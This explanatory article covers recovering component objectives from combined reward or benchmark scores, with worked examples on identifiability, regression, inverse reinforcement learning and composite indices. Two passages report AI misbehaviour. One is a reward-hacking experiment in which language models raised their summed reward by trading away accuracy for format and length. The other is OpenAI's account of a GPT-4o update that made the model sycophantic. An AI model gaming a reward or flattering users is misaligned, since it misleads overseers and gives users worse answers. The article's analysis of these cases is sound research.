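# Splitting a combined reward or benchmark score into the objectives it contains

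## What it means to split a combined score

A combined score is one number that stands for performance on several objectives. It is usually a weighted sum, calculated by multiplying the score on each objective, called a component, by a weight and adding the results. Developers of AI systems use combined scores as rewards that models are trained to increase. They also use them in evaluation, ranking models by their average score across many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Splitting a combined score means working out from that number how well the model did on each objective, how much each objective counted, or both. Depending on what one already knows and what one wants to find out, this may take only simple arithmetic, or it may be impossible with any amount of data.

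### One answer, three objectives

Suppose a language model answers a maths problem and a program marks the answer on three objectives. It gives 1 for accuracy if the final result is right, 1 for format if the working and the result are in the required places, and 1 for length if the response stays under a limit. Each failure earns 0. The program then adds the three marks, so every weight is 1. The list of marks before the addition is the reward profile, written here in the order (accuracy, format, length). Turning the profile into one number is called scalarisation.

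There are eight possible profiles but only four possible totals:

| Total | Profiles that produce it |
|---|---|
| 3 | (1,1,1) |
| 2 | (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) |
| 1 | (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) |
| 0 | (0,0,0) |

A total of 3 means the answer is right, tidy and short, and a total of 0 means it is none of these. A total of 2 could mean the answer is right and tidy but too long, right and short but untidy, or tidy and short but wrong. All three answers get the same total, although few maths teachers would give the wrong one the same mark as the other two.

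The example simplifies a real experiment. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with these three components at equal weight. Responses got full marks for length up to 2,800 tokens (word fragments), and the mark then fell linearly to zero at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so format and length together gained about 0.70. Anyone watching only the total would have thought the run was going well. This shows that the problem can occur, but one run is not enough to tell how often it does.

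Developers commonly add rewards in this way. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of a model trained to reason at length, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. When the model mixed English and Chinese in its working, the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance for more readable text. The weights can also differ. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length in its experiments. If every component were strictly 0 or 1, those weights would give the eight profiles eight different totals and remove the ambiguity in the table, so addition does not always destroy the information about the parts. In the experiments themselves, however, accuracy also takes values between 0 and 1.

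### Where the totals come from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose on or off at a given temperature. The policy starts out more or less random, and over many trials training shifts it towards choices that brought more reward. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt, and the action is a whole response, which usually receives a single reward.

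One widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples a group of responses (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1), scores them, and works out how much better or worse each one did than the rest of its group. The result is the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

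Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is calculated using only the total reward. Take four responses to the same maths problem with the profiles (1,1,1), (0,1,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,0). Their totals are 3, 2, 2 and 1, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The last response has the right answer, but training makes it less likely. Training does not push the two wrong responses either way. *GDEPO* (2026) proves in general that a correct response can get a negative advantage in this way. According to *GDPO* (2026), the usual approach with several rewards is still to add them and apply GRPO to the sum, even though different combinations of rewards then produce the same advantages.

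No program can check some qualities, such as whether an explanation is helpful. Developers then show a person two responses to one prompt and record which of them the person prefers. That record is a preference label. To get from labels to rewards they need a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

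P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

When two responses have equal rewards, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent. An advantage of one point raises it to about 73 per cent, and two points to about 88. If a person's choices followed the total in the maths example, which is a large assumption, that person would pick the wrong but tidy answer over the right but long one half the time. Lambert points out that only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response one number, to a large collection of labels recording which response a person preferred. In this case nobody wrote down a sum. Accuracy, tidiness and length may all have affected the person's judgement, but the label records only the preference.

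A benchmark average is calculated like the summed reward, with a division at the end. In Yuan and colleagues' evaluation on three sets of maths problems, one small model scored 55.92 out of 100 for accuracy, 25.58 for format and 56.42 for length before training, an average of 45.97. After training on the equally weighted sum, it scored 37.53, 94.36 and 94.18, an average of 75.35. The average rose by about 29 points while accuracy fell by about 18.

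### Three different questions

Someone who asks whether a combined score can be split may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Given one total and known weights, what were the components?
2. Given many totals and their components, what were the weights?
3. Given only totals, what were the components and the weights?

People often run them together, and a good answer to one of them may be worthless as an answer to another.

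The table above covers a single total with known weights. With weights of 1, a total of 2 leaves three candidates, and the total alone can't narrow them further.

Recovering the weights is often much easier. Suppose a developer has the profiles and totals of some responses but has lost the weights. A response with the profile (1,1,0) has a total of 1.5, another with (1,0,1) has 1.3, and a third with (0,1,1) has 0.8. These totals give three equations with three unknowns, and the only solution is 1.0 for accuracy, 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length. When the data are a person's choices instead of exact totals, the weights represent how much that person cared about each quality, and recovering them gives an estimate that depends on a model of choice such as Bradley-Terry.

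The problem is far worse when only the totals are available. In the equally weighted example, swapping the accuracy and format marks in every profile turns right but untidy answers into wrong but tidy ones, yet every total stays the same. If the weights are unequal but also unknown, swapping them along with the marks has the same result. Doubling a weight and halving the component it multiplies also leaves the totals unchanged. We can't tell from the totals alone which part is accuracy, so a method that claims to find accuracy in them must use information from somewhere else.

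### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data, so that kind of data can't be used to choose between them. For example, the profiles (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) are observationally equivalent to anyone who sees only their equally weighted total.

This problem is different from a shortage of data. If the developer with the lost weights had only the first two responses, the weights could be 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, or 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The third response determines which weights are correct, and it is the same kind of observation as the first two. More observations of the same kind can't help the person with a total of 2, because the program will get 2 every time it adds up the same three marks. A different kind of observation, such as a look at the answer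 key, would help.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied this problem for methods that infer a reward from behaviour or preferences. They write that several rewards will often be consistent with a given source of data "even in the limit of infinite data". For example, if two rewards lead to the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. They sort all possible rewards into groups, placing two rewards in the same group when they would produce identical data. Even perfect data of that kind could not distinguish between rewards within a group. They call this partial identifiability because the data may exclude many rewards without identifying a single one. In the maths example, a total of 2 excludes five of the eight profiles and leaves three.

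This ambiguity can be harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an agent whose rewards in four situations are either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The agent would behave identically with either set in every environment, and choosing between them is a choice of units, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Skalse and colleagues argue that if every reward in a group leads to the same outcome in a given application, there is no need to know which one is true. By this test, the three profiles behind a total of 2 are interchangeable for computing a GRPO advantage, which is the same for all of them, but not for finding out whether the model got the sum right.

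### Why people want the parts

The most common practical reason to split a combined score is to diagnose problems. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. The reward for that task adds up a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller terms for things like staying upright. When an agent fails, the cause may be badly balanced objectives, too little exploration or missing information about its surroundings, and it is hard to tell which from the combined reward. The researchers trained the agent to predict future reward separately for each component. They also measured each component's influence, which is roughly how much the agent's choice of action would change if that component were absent. A component can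 account for much of the total but have almost no influence, because the agent collects most of it whatever it does. A component's "contribution" can therefore mean its share of the total or its effect on decisions, and a split that measures the share may not show the effect.

Keeping the objectives separate also helps when priorities change. In the scheme of MacGlashan and colleagues, the weights stay outside the separate forecasts, so a designer can evaluate the same policy under new weights without learning the forecasts again. Similarly, in the maths example, a developer who later decides that accuracy should count three times as much can recompute the scores from the profiles, but not from the totals alone. The two right answers with a total of 2 move up to 4, and the wrong one stays at 2.

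Developers also worry that training is sacrificing one objective to others while the combined score looks healthy. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, posted in May 2025, describes a 25 April update that made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. OpenAI presented this as what it believed had happened, so the case is stronger evidence that developers worry about such trade-offs than that this one occurred exactly as described.

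Rankings also need a separate score for each objective, because a lead that comes only from neat formatting is of little use to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

There are broadly three views on how to handle a combined score. The first is that a single number is enough, because training and choosing both require a single verdict and many of the differences behind equal totals never matter. The second is that an analyst can recover the parts from many totals, given varied enough data and some assumptions about how the totals arose. The third is that developers must record the score on each objective before adding them up, because several quite different profiles may fit the same total if only the total is kept.

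## When a sum determines its parts and when it does not

The number of profiles that fit a total depends on the weights and on the values each component can take. In the maths example, equal weights left the totals 1 and 2 ambiguous, but weights of 4 for accuracy, 2 for format and 1 for length give each of the eight profiles a different total from 0 to 7. A total of 5 can then only be 4 + 1, which means the answer is correct and short but badly formatted. Writing the total in binary gives the profile, so 5 becomes 101.

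### Weights that work as a code

A weighted total of 0/1 marks determines each mark when no two different sets of weights have the same sum. Making each weight larger than the sum of all the smaller ones guarantees this, as with 4, 2 and 1. Other weights can also work, such as 6, 5 and 3, which give eight different totals even though 6 is less than 5 + 3.

Doubling weights also set priorities. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for accuracy, tidiness and brevity, a right answer that is untidy and too long scores 4, while a wrong answer that is tidy and short scores 3, so accuracy outranks everything else combined. Many developers would accept that. With ten components, though, the largest weight is 512 times the smallest, and few people have ten objectives whose importance doubles at every step. Nearly equal weights avoid this problem. With 1.00, 1.01 and 1.03, a total of 2.01 means right and tidy,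 2.03 means right and short, and 2.04 means tidy and short. But these totals differ only in the second decimal place, so rounding them to one decimal loses the information about which objectives were met.

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each 4-2-1 total includes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an analyst rounds to the nearest whole number. For totals from 1 to 6, the analyst will be wrong about 32 per cent of the time. Being off by one can change every mark, since a total of 3 means (0,1,1) and a total of 4 means (1,0,0). If the error is independent each time, scoring the same response repeatedly and averaging will solve this, because the problem is only a shortage of data.

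No amount of repetition helps with partial marks. If accuracy can be 0.5, then (0.5,1,1) also has a total of 5. If all three marks can take any value between 0 and 1, the analyst has a single equation,

4 × accuracy + 2 × format + length = 5

with three unknowns and infinitely many solutions. Averages over many responses have the same defect even when every single mark is 0 or 1, because the share of right answers can fall anywhere in between.

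Rescaling the totals also prevents decoding. In a GRPO group of two responses with different totals, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the totals were 7 and 0 or 5 and 4. Decodable weights are therefore useful mainly for recovering the separate scores from old logs of exact, unscaled totals. A developer who can still choose the weights usually has the separate scores and could store them instead.

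### Recovering the weights when the components are on record

If a log contains both profiles and totals, linear regression can estimate the weights by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted totals. This works only if the components vary separately. Suppose every tidy answer in the log is also short, and every untidy one is too long. Format and length then receive the same mark on every response, so weights of 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same totals as 0.8 and 0, or 0.1 and 0.7. The log shows only that the two weights sum to 0.8, and more responses of the same kind would not help determine the individual weights.

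Components that move together most of the time, but not always, cause a milder problem called collinearity. The weights are identifiable, but the estimates are imprecise, because regression can learn a component's weight only from the part of its variation that the other components don't predict. The variance inflation factor measures the loss:

variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of a component's variance that a regression on the other components can predict. With two components, it is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.95 gives an R² of 0.9025. That leaves 0.0975 of the variance to learn from, and 1 ÷ 0.0975 is about 10.

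| Correlation between two components | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |
| 1 | infinite | no estimate |

Suppose two graded components, tidiness and brevity, each have a standard deviation of 1, the totals have a random error of the same size, and there are 400 responses. If the components are uncorrelated, each estimated weight has a standard error of 0.05, and the 95 per cent interval for a true weight of 0.3 is roughly 0.2 to 0.4. At a correlation of 0.95, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.6, so the analyst can't be sure that the component counts at all. The analyst would need about 4,100 responses to restore the original precision. Even with 400 responses, though, the sum of the two weights still has a standard error of about 0.05, so the analyst knows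 how much the components count together but has little idea how that weight divides between them.

A developer who can choose the responses can add a few dozen that are tidy but long, or short but untidy, instead of collecting ten times as many. These additions break the correlation between tidiness and brevity.

Low correlations between pairs of components don't rule out collinearity. If a tenth component is the average of nine independent ones with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.33, yet the nine together predict it perfectly. Omitting a component can also bias the estimated weights of the components it correlates with. Suppose the log omits length, whose true weight is 0.3, and length has a correlation of 0.95 with format and the same variance. Regression will then give format a weight of about 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.785 instead of 0.5. More data will make this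 estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

### From a ranking to a score for each attribute

Regression needs numerical totals, and a person choosing between options often provides only an order of preference. The theory of additive conjoint measurement covers this case. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, gave conditions under which an order over options with known attributes fixes a numerical score for each attribute. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, state the model in its modern form. A person ranks option x at least as high as option y exactly when

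u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … ≥ u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂) + …

where x₁ is the level of the first attribute in option x and u₁ is the function that gives each level its score.

The main condition is independence, which means that when two options share the same level of an attribute, that level must not affect which option the person prefers. Suppose someone prefers tidy layout in right answers but not in wrong ones, because it makes wrong answers more misleading. This ranking violates independence, so no additive scores can represent it. The person must also rank all options consistently. If there are only two attributes, there is a further condition on how trade-offs combine. The attributes must also be graded finely enough for a change in one to balance a change in another exactly, and no difference may be infinitely important compared with another.

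Marks of 0 and 1 do not meet the fine-grading requirement. Weights of 4, 2, 1, weights of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and weights of 100, 10, 1 all put the eight maths profiles in the same order, so even a complete ranking of the profiles is not enough to determine which weights were used.

When attributes are graded, an analyst can measure one against the other. In an example adapted from Auriau and colleagues, a buyer finds an electric car with a range of 200 km at €30,000 as good as one with 400 km at €34,000. The analyst then raises the price of the 200 km car to €34,000 and asks what price would make the 400 km car equally good. Suppose the answer is €39,000. Both price rises cancel the same gain in range, so the step from €30,000 to €34,000 matters as much to this buyer as the step from €34,000 to €39,000. Repeating the question marks out equal steps of value along the price scale, and the analyst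 can do the same for range by swapping the roles of price and range.

The resulting scores are unique except for the choice of a zero point for each attribute and one unit common to all of them. Adding 5 to the range score of every car changes no comparison, and neither does doubling all the scores. Doubling only the price scores would change how the €30,000 car compares with the €34,000 one. The analyst can therefore compare the importance of a particular change in price with that of a particular change in range, but cannot say how much of a car's value comes from its price without first choosing a zero point.

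Auriau and colleagues also prove that a finite number of well-chosen questions is enough to identify two people's scores from unnamed answers. Each question goes to both people at once, so the analyst might receive €34,000 and €43,000 from a long-distance traveller and a commuter without knowing who gave which answer. The proof assumes noiseless answers and scores that follow straight lines between known breakpoints, and the analyst knows the range and price of every car. Questions within each stretch between breakpoints yield a pair of slopes, and questions that span two neighbouring stretches show which slopes belong to the same person.

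### When only the totals are known

Without the attributes, even perfect knowledge of every total leaves the parts open. Let g be any function that assigns a number to each response. Then

total = component A + component B = (component A + g) + (component B − g)

The new components fit every observation as well as the old ones. For example, if g is the number of exclamation marks in the response, the new "accuracy" component rewards exclamation marks and the new "format" component penalises them by the same amount. Knowing that the components can only be 0 or 1 narrows the choice of g, but still allows the swap of accuracy and format in the previous section. Factor analysis, which explains correlated scores by a few unobserved variables, has a related ambiguity called rotation.

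Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, write that a reward has an "endless array" of decompositions. Two trivial ones are to give each of n components an equal share of the reward everywhere, and to put the whole reward in one component and zero in the rest. To choose among decompositions, they require that an agent pursuing one component collect as little as possible of the others, and that every component be worth pursuing. They trained a neural network to find splits that meet these requirements. In a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner, the network divided the corners between two halves of the grid when they asked for two components, and made each corner a separate component when they asked for four.

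The reward itself does not determine whether the grid has two components or four. If the corners give equal rewards, symmetry also makes a split into top and bottom as good as one into left and right. The requirement also suits some problems better than others. Grimm and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, their best decomposition never divides the reward of a single state between components. This is sensible for coins in different corners, but in the maths example a correct and tidy answer earns one point for each quality, so a method that assigns both points to one component would get the marking scheme wrong.

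### When even the total is unknown

So far the analyst has known either the totals or how the options rank by total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour alone, and more than one total reward can fit the same behaviour. This is partly because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to.

Suppose that a reward arriving one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Give every state an arbitrary number, called its potential, and change the rewards as follows:

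new reward = old reward + γ × potential of next state − potential of current state

Suppose γ = 0.9 and one state has a potential of 10, while all the others have 0. Moving into that state adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel. Over a long run, the new rewards change the value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this change, known as potential shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

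Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for an agent that values some randomness in its choices. Such an agent takes better actions more often but tries all of them, and the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. This is far more informative than an agent that always takes its best action. Even so, for any observed policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

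reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(next state)

makes π optimal. Here s is the state, a is the action, and λ measures how much the agent values randomness. The function v is then the agent's expected future reward from each state, including the value it places on randomness. A count of unknowns shows why it is free. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find. The policy provides four independent probabilities in each state, because the fifth is whatever is left over, and so 40 in all. Ten numbers remain undetermined, one per state.

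If a language model's whole response counts as a single action, the same reasoning leaves one unknown constant for each prompt. An observer could therefore compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but not of responses to different prompts.

A second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose an agent chooses between option X, which ends the task immediately, and option Y, which leads to one more reward before the task ends. With λ = 1, the log odds of choosing Y are d + γp, where d is the immediate reward of Y minus that of X, and p is the later reward. An agent with γ = 0.95 chooses Y 71 per cent of the time, so the log odds are 0.9. That fits d = −1 and p = 2, but also d = 0 and p = 0.95, and infinitely many other pairs. A second agent, with γ = 0.25, chooses Y 38 per cent of the time, so its log odds are −0.5. Subtracting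 the second equation from the first gives 0.7p = 1.4, so p = 2 and d = −1.

In the general case, Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's policies under two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have different consequences, determine its reward up to a constant, provided that no shaping term other than a constant fits both cases. They tested this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, starting the search for the reward from six random points. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, the search reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it consistently found the right rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

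The test assumed exact knowledge of both policies. Cao and colleagues warn that when the policies are estimated, the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimates do not become large errors in the answer. Collinearity is again a problem when two agents have almost the same discount factor, because their equations are almost the same. The method also recovers only a total reward, which can still be decomposed in infinitely many ways.

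### A weight is not a contribution

Knowing the weights for certain doesn't settle how much each component matters. Suppose a ranking averages two uncorrelated benchmarks with equal weights, and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 on one and 1 on the other. For uncorrelated components, the share of the total's variance due to each is

share = weight² × variance ÷ sum of (weight² × variance) over all components

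If a total combines two benchmarks whose scores have variances of 100 and 1, the benchmark with the wider spread accounts for about 99 per cent of the differences between models. Removing the other would hardly change the ranking. Similarly, if all 16 responses in a GRPO group are correctly formatted, the format reward adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting the group mean removes it, however large its weight.

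*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examines this problem in composite indicators, the combined scores used to rank countries and universities. In its example, a dean averages scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for 7/9 of the variance of the average. The paper gives 1/63 as the share for each of the other two, but its formula gives 1/9, which makes the shares add up to 1.

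Dividing each score by its standard deviation equalises the variances but leaves the correlations unchanged. Suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The squared correlation with the average is then 0.66 for each of the first two and 0.23 for publications, so the average follows publications less closely even though the weights are equal. These three figures add up to 1.54, because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted for both, so they can't be read as shares of the variance. Dividing each weighted component's covariance with the total by the total's variance gives contributions that do add up to 1, here about 0.39, 0.39 and 0.23. But a contribution can be negative. If the two benchmarks with standard deviations of 10 and 1 had a correlation of −0.5, their contributions would be 104 per cent and −4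 per cent.

In real indices, too, a component's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the score. Paruolo and colleagues measured that influence by estimating how far the variance of an index would fall, on average, if the component were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11 per cent and income per head 33 per cent, but the estimated falls in variance were nearly equal, at 81 per cent for enrolment and 84 per cent for income. All four components were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth.

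An index designer can calculate the weights from the intended importance of each component. For standardised components, Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, multiply the list of intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. In the dean's case, this changes equal weights to 1 for publications and 0.59 for each of the others, and all three then have a squared correlation of 0.46 with the total. Beauducel and Kock also simulated data with five components and gave two of them double weight, which should have made their shared variance with the total four times that of the rest. The corrected weights produced this ratio every time, but plain weighting did so only when the correlations between components were nearly uniform.

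The correction can require negative weights. Suppose two components have a correlation of 0.9, and the designer wants one of them to correlate twice as strongly with the total as the other. The formula then gives weights in the ratio 0.55 to −0.40. Anyone who improved on the less important component alone would lose points, which is strange in a ranking and dangerous in a training reward. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match the stated importance of the components in five indices and needed negative weights in four of them.

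### Products and the need for a convention

Some combined scores multiply their components. With accuracy × format, an answer earns 1 if it is both correct and correctly formatted, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that both components are 1, but a score of 0 could mean that either one or both are 0. Even with a score of 1, it is unclear how much each component contributed. The score would drop to 0 if either were missing, so each seems to account for the whole point.

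The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint gain among the members of a team by averaging what each member adds over all the orders in which they could join. At (0,0), the product of accuracy and format is 0. Whichever component rises from 0 to 1 first adds nothing, and the other then adds 1, so each contributes ½ on average over the two orders. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the whole gain, gives interchangeable components equal shares, gives nothing to a component that never makes a difference, and gives each component the sum of its separate contributions when two scores are added.

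The split still depends on the starting point. A developer might measure progress from (0.5, 0), a model that got half its answers right and never formatted them properly. If accuracy rises first, the product stays at 0 and format later adds 1. If format rises first, it adds 0.5 and accuracy adds the other 0.5. The averages are now 0.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for format, even though the final profile is still (1, 1). With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and each component contributes its weight times its change from the starting point.

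## The case for a single number

Splitting a total is useful only to someone who needs the parts, and an agent can choose between options without them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) uses the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its weighted totals for two routes to the airport are 7 and 6. It takes the first route, whether the seven points come mostly from safety or mostly from punctuality.

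### One number as a goal

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, or scalar, that an agent receives over time. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising reward. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company.

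Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton knew that objectives conflict. They wrote in *Reward is enough* (2021) that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", a passage that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. Silver and colleagues also preferred one general method to special methods for problems with several objectives, because solving the general problem also solves the special cases.

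Another argument for a single number is that choosing involves a trade-off even when nobody writes down a weight. If a taxi uses 2 extra kilowatt-hours to save 10 minutes, that choice implies 10 minutes are worth more than 2 kilowatt-hours. Suppose the taxi then passes up a chance to save 12 minutes for 1 kilowatt-hour on its next trip. Over both trips it has saved 10 minutes for 2 kilowatt-hours, when the opposite choices would have saved 12 minutes for 1. A fixed exchange rate between time and energy avoids this kind of waste, and a weighted sum is one way to apply it.

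Developers do set such rates. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training language models to search for information and use it to answer questions. In the runs with a single summed reward, the total was the answer's score plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the information. Both scores ranged from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.6 with full progress therefore beats one that scores 0.8 with none, by 0.85 to 0.80, but a perfect answer always beats one that scores 0. The researchers compared several weights on 3,840 saved attempts, checking how often adding the weighted progress score would reverse the order of two attempts or the sign of an advantage. They needed the separate scores to choose the weight, but after that the training update needed only the sum.

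### The axioms behind a scalar reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They give five axioms that determine which rankings a reward can reproduce. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

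The first axiom, completeness, requires a person to either prefer one option or be indifferent for every pair of options. Someone who has no idea how to compare justice with mercy doesn't meet this requirement. Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the banana if it comes with a coin, while someone who can't compare two careers may be no closer to a decision after a small rise in one of the salaries. The second axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate to also prefer the apple to the chocolate, which rules out cycles.

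Independence concerns choices between lotteries. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This must hold however the coin is weighted. Both flips give you chocolate on tails, so the chocolate should not affect your choice.

Continuity requires that if the apple is your favourite and the chocolate your least favourite, some lottery between them is exactly as good to you as a banana. Suppose that lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of the apple and a 30 per cent chance of the chocolate. If the apple has a value of 1 and the chocolate 0, the banana is worth 0.7. By independence, a coin toss between a banana and chocolate is as good as a 35 per cent chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise, so its value is 0.35, the average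 of 0.7 and 0. The value of any lottery is likewise the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of this scale are arbitrary.

These four axioms are enough for a scalar reward to exist, because the reward for each step can be the rise in the value of the history so far. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, however, and most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. They prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when its values follow the rule

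value of a step and what follows it = reward for the step + γ × value of what follows

where γ is again the discount factor, which can now differ from step to step. An earlier step can therefore make later differences matter less, but can't reverse them.

Wanting a different dinner every night breaks the fifth axiom. You prefer pasta after pizza and pizza after pasta, so the reward for pasta would have to be both higher and lower than the reward for pizza. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). That paper proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and it gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task can be. Precup and Singh co-wrote both that paper and "Reward is enough". The usual remedy is to include the missing history, here yesterday's dinner, in the agent's description of its situation. The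 problem is less pressing when a language model receives one reward for a whole response, since the developer can calculate that reward from everything in the response.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even when a reward that matches a ranking exists, it can be hard to find. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs the reward from the ranking, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. But the algorithm requires access to the answer to any comparison, including exact break-even points between lotteries, and developers have a limited number of noisy labels. The number of possible steps can also be very large. If a whole response counts as one step, a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

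Interconnects' blog post on the hypothesis, *Reward is not enough*, accepts that a precise reward function for a person may exist but doubts that it is worth looking for. People's goals may change, so a reward that was right when a developer began measuring it could be wrong by the time they finish.

The theorem determines the total reward up to the choice of unit. This is more than an observer can learn from behaviour alone, because a complete ranking also covers histories that the agent would never choose. Potential shaping, for instance, would change how histories with different endings compare. But the ranking is of whole histories, so, like any other exact record of totals, it does not determine how the reward splits into components.

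### Goals that no weighted sum can express

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a task with several objectives can be reduced to one Markov reward. A reward that makes one chosen policy optimal always exists if that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. Skalse and Abate go further and require the reward to rank all policies in the right order. Training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish a poor policy from a worse one.

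Under this stricter definition, they prove that a Markov reward can express the task only if some weighted sum of the component rewards can. This excludes a developer who wants to judge each model by its weakest objective. Suppose three models have these average scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Lower of the two | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
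| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The developer prefers R. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, R scores 0.4 and the scores of P and Q average 0.5, so at least one of P and Q beats R. Negative weights could put R first, but they would reward mistakes.

The lower of two averages is itself a single number, and a buyer can rank finished models by it. Turning it into a reward for each response is difficult. A model that alternates between right but untidy answers and tidy but wrong ones averages 0.5 on both correctness and tidiness, so its lower average is 0.5. But the lower mark on every response is 0, so their average is 0 too. The developer can therefore use the lower average to score the model as a whole, but can't obtain it by adding up rewards for separate responses.

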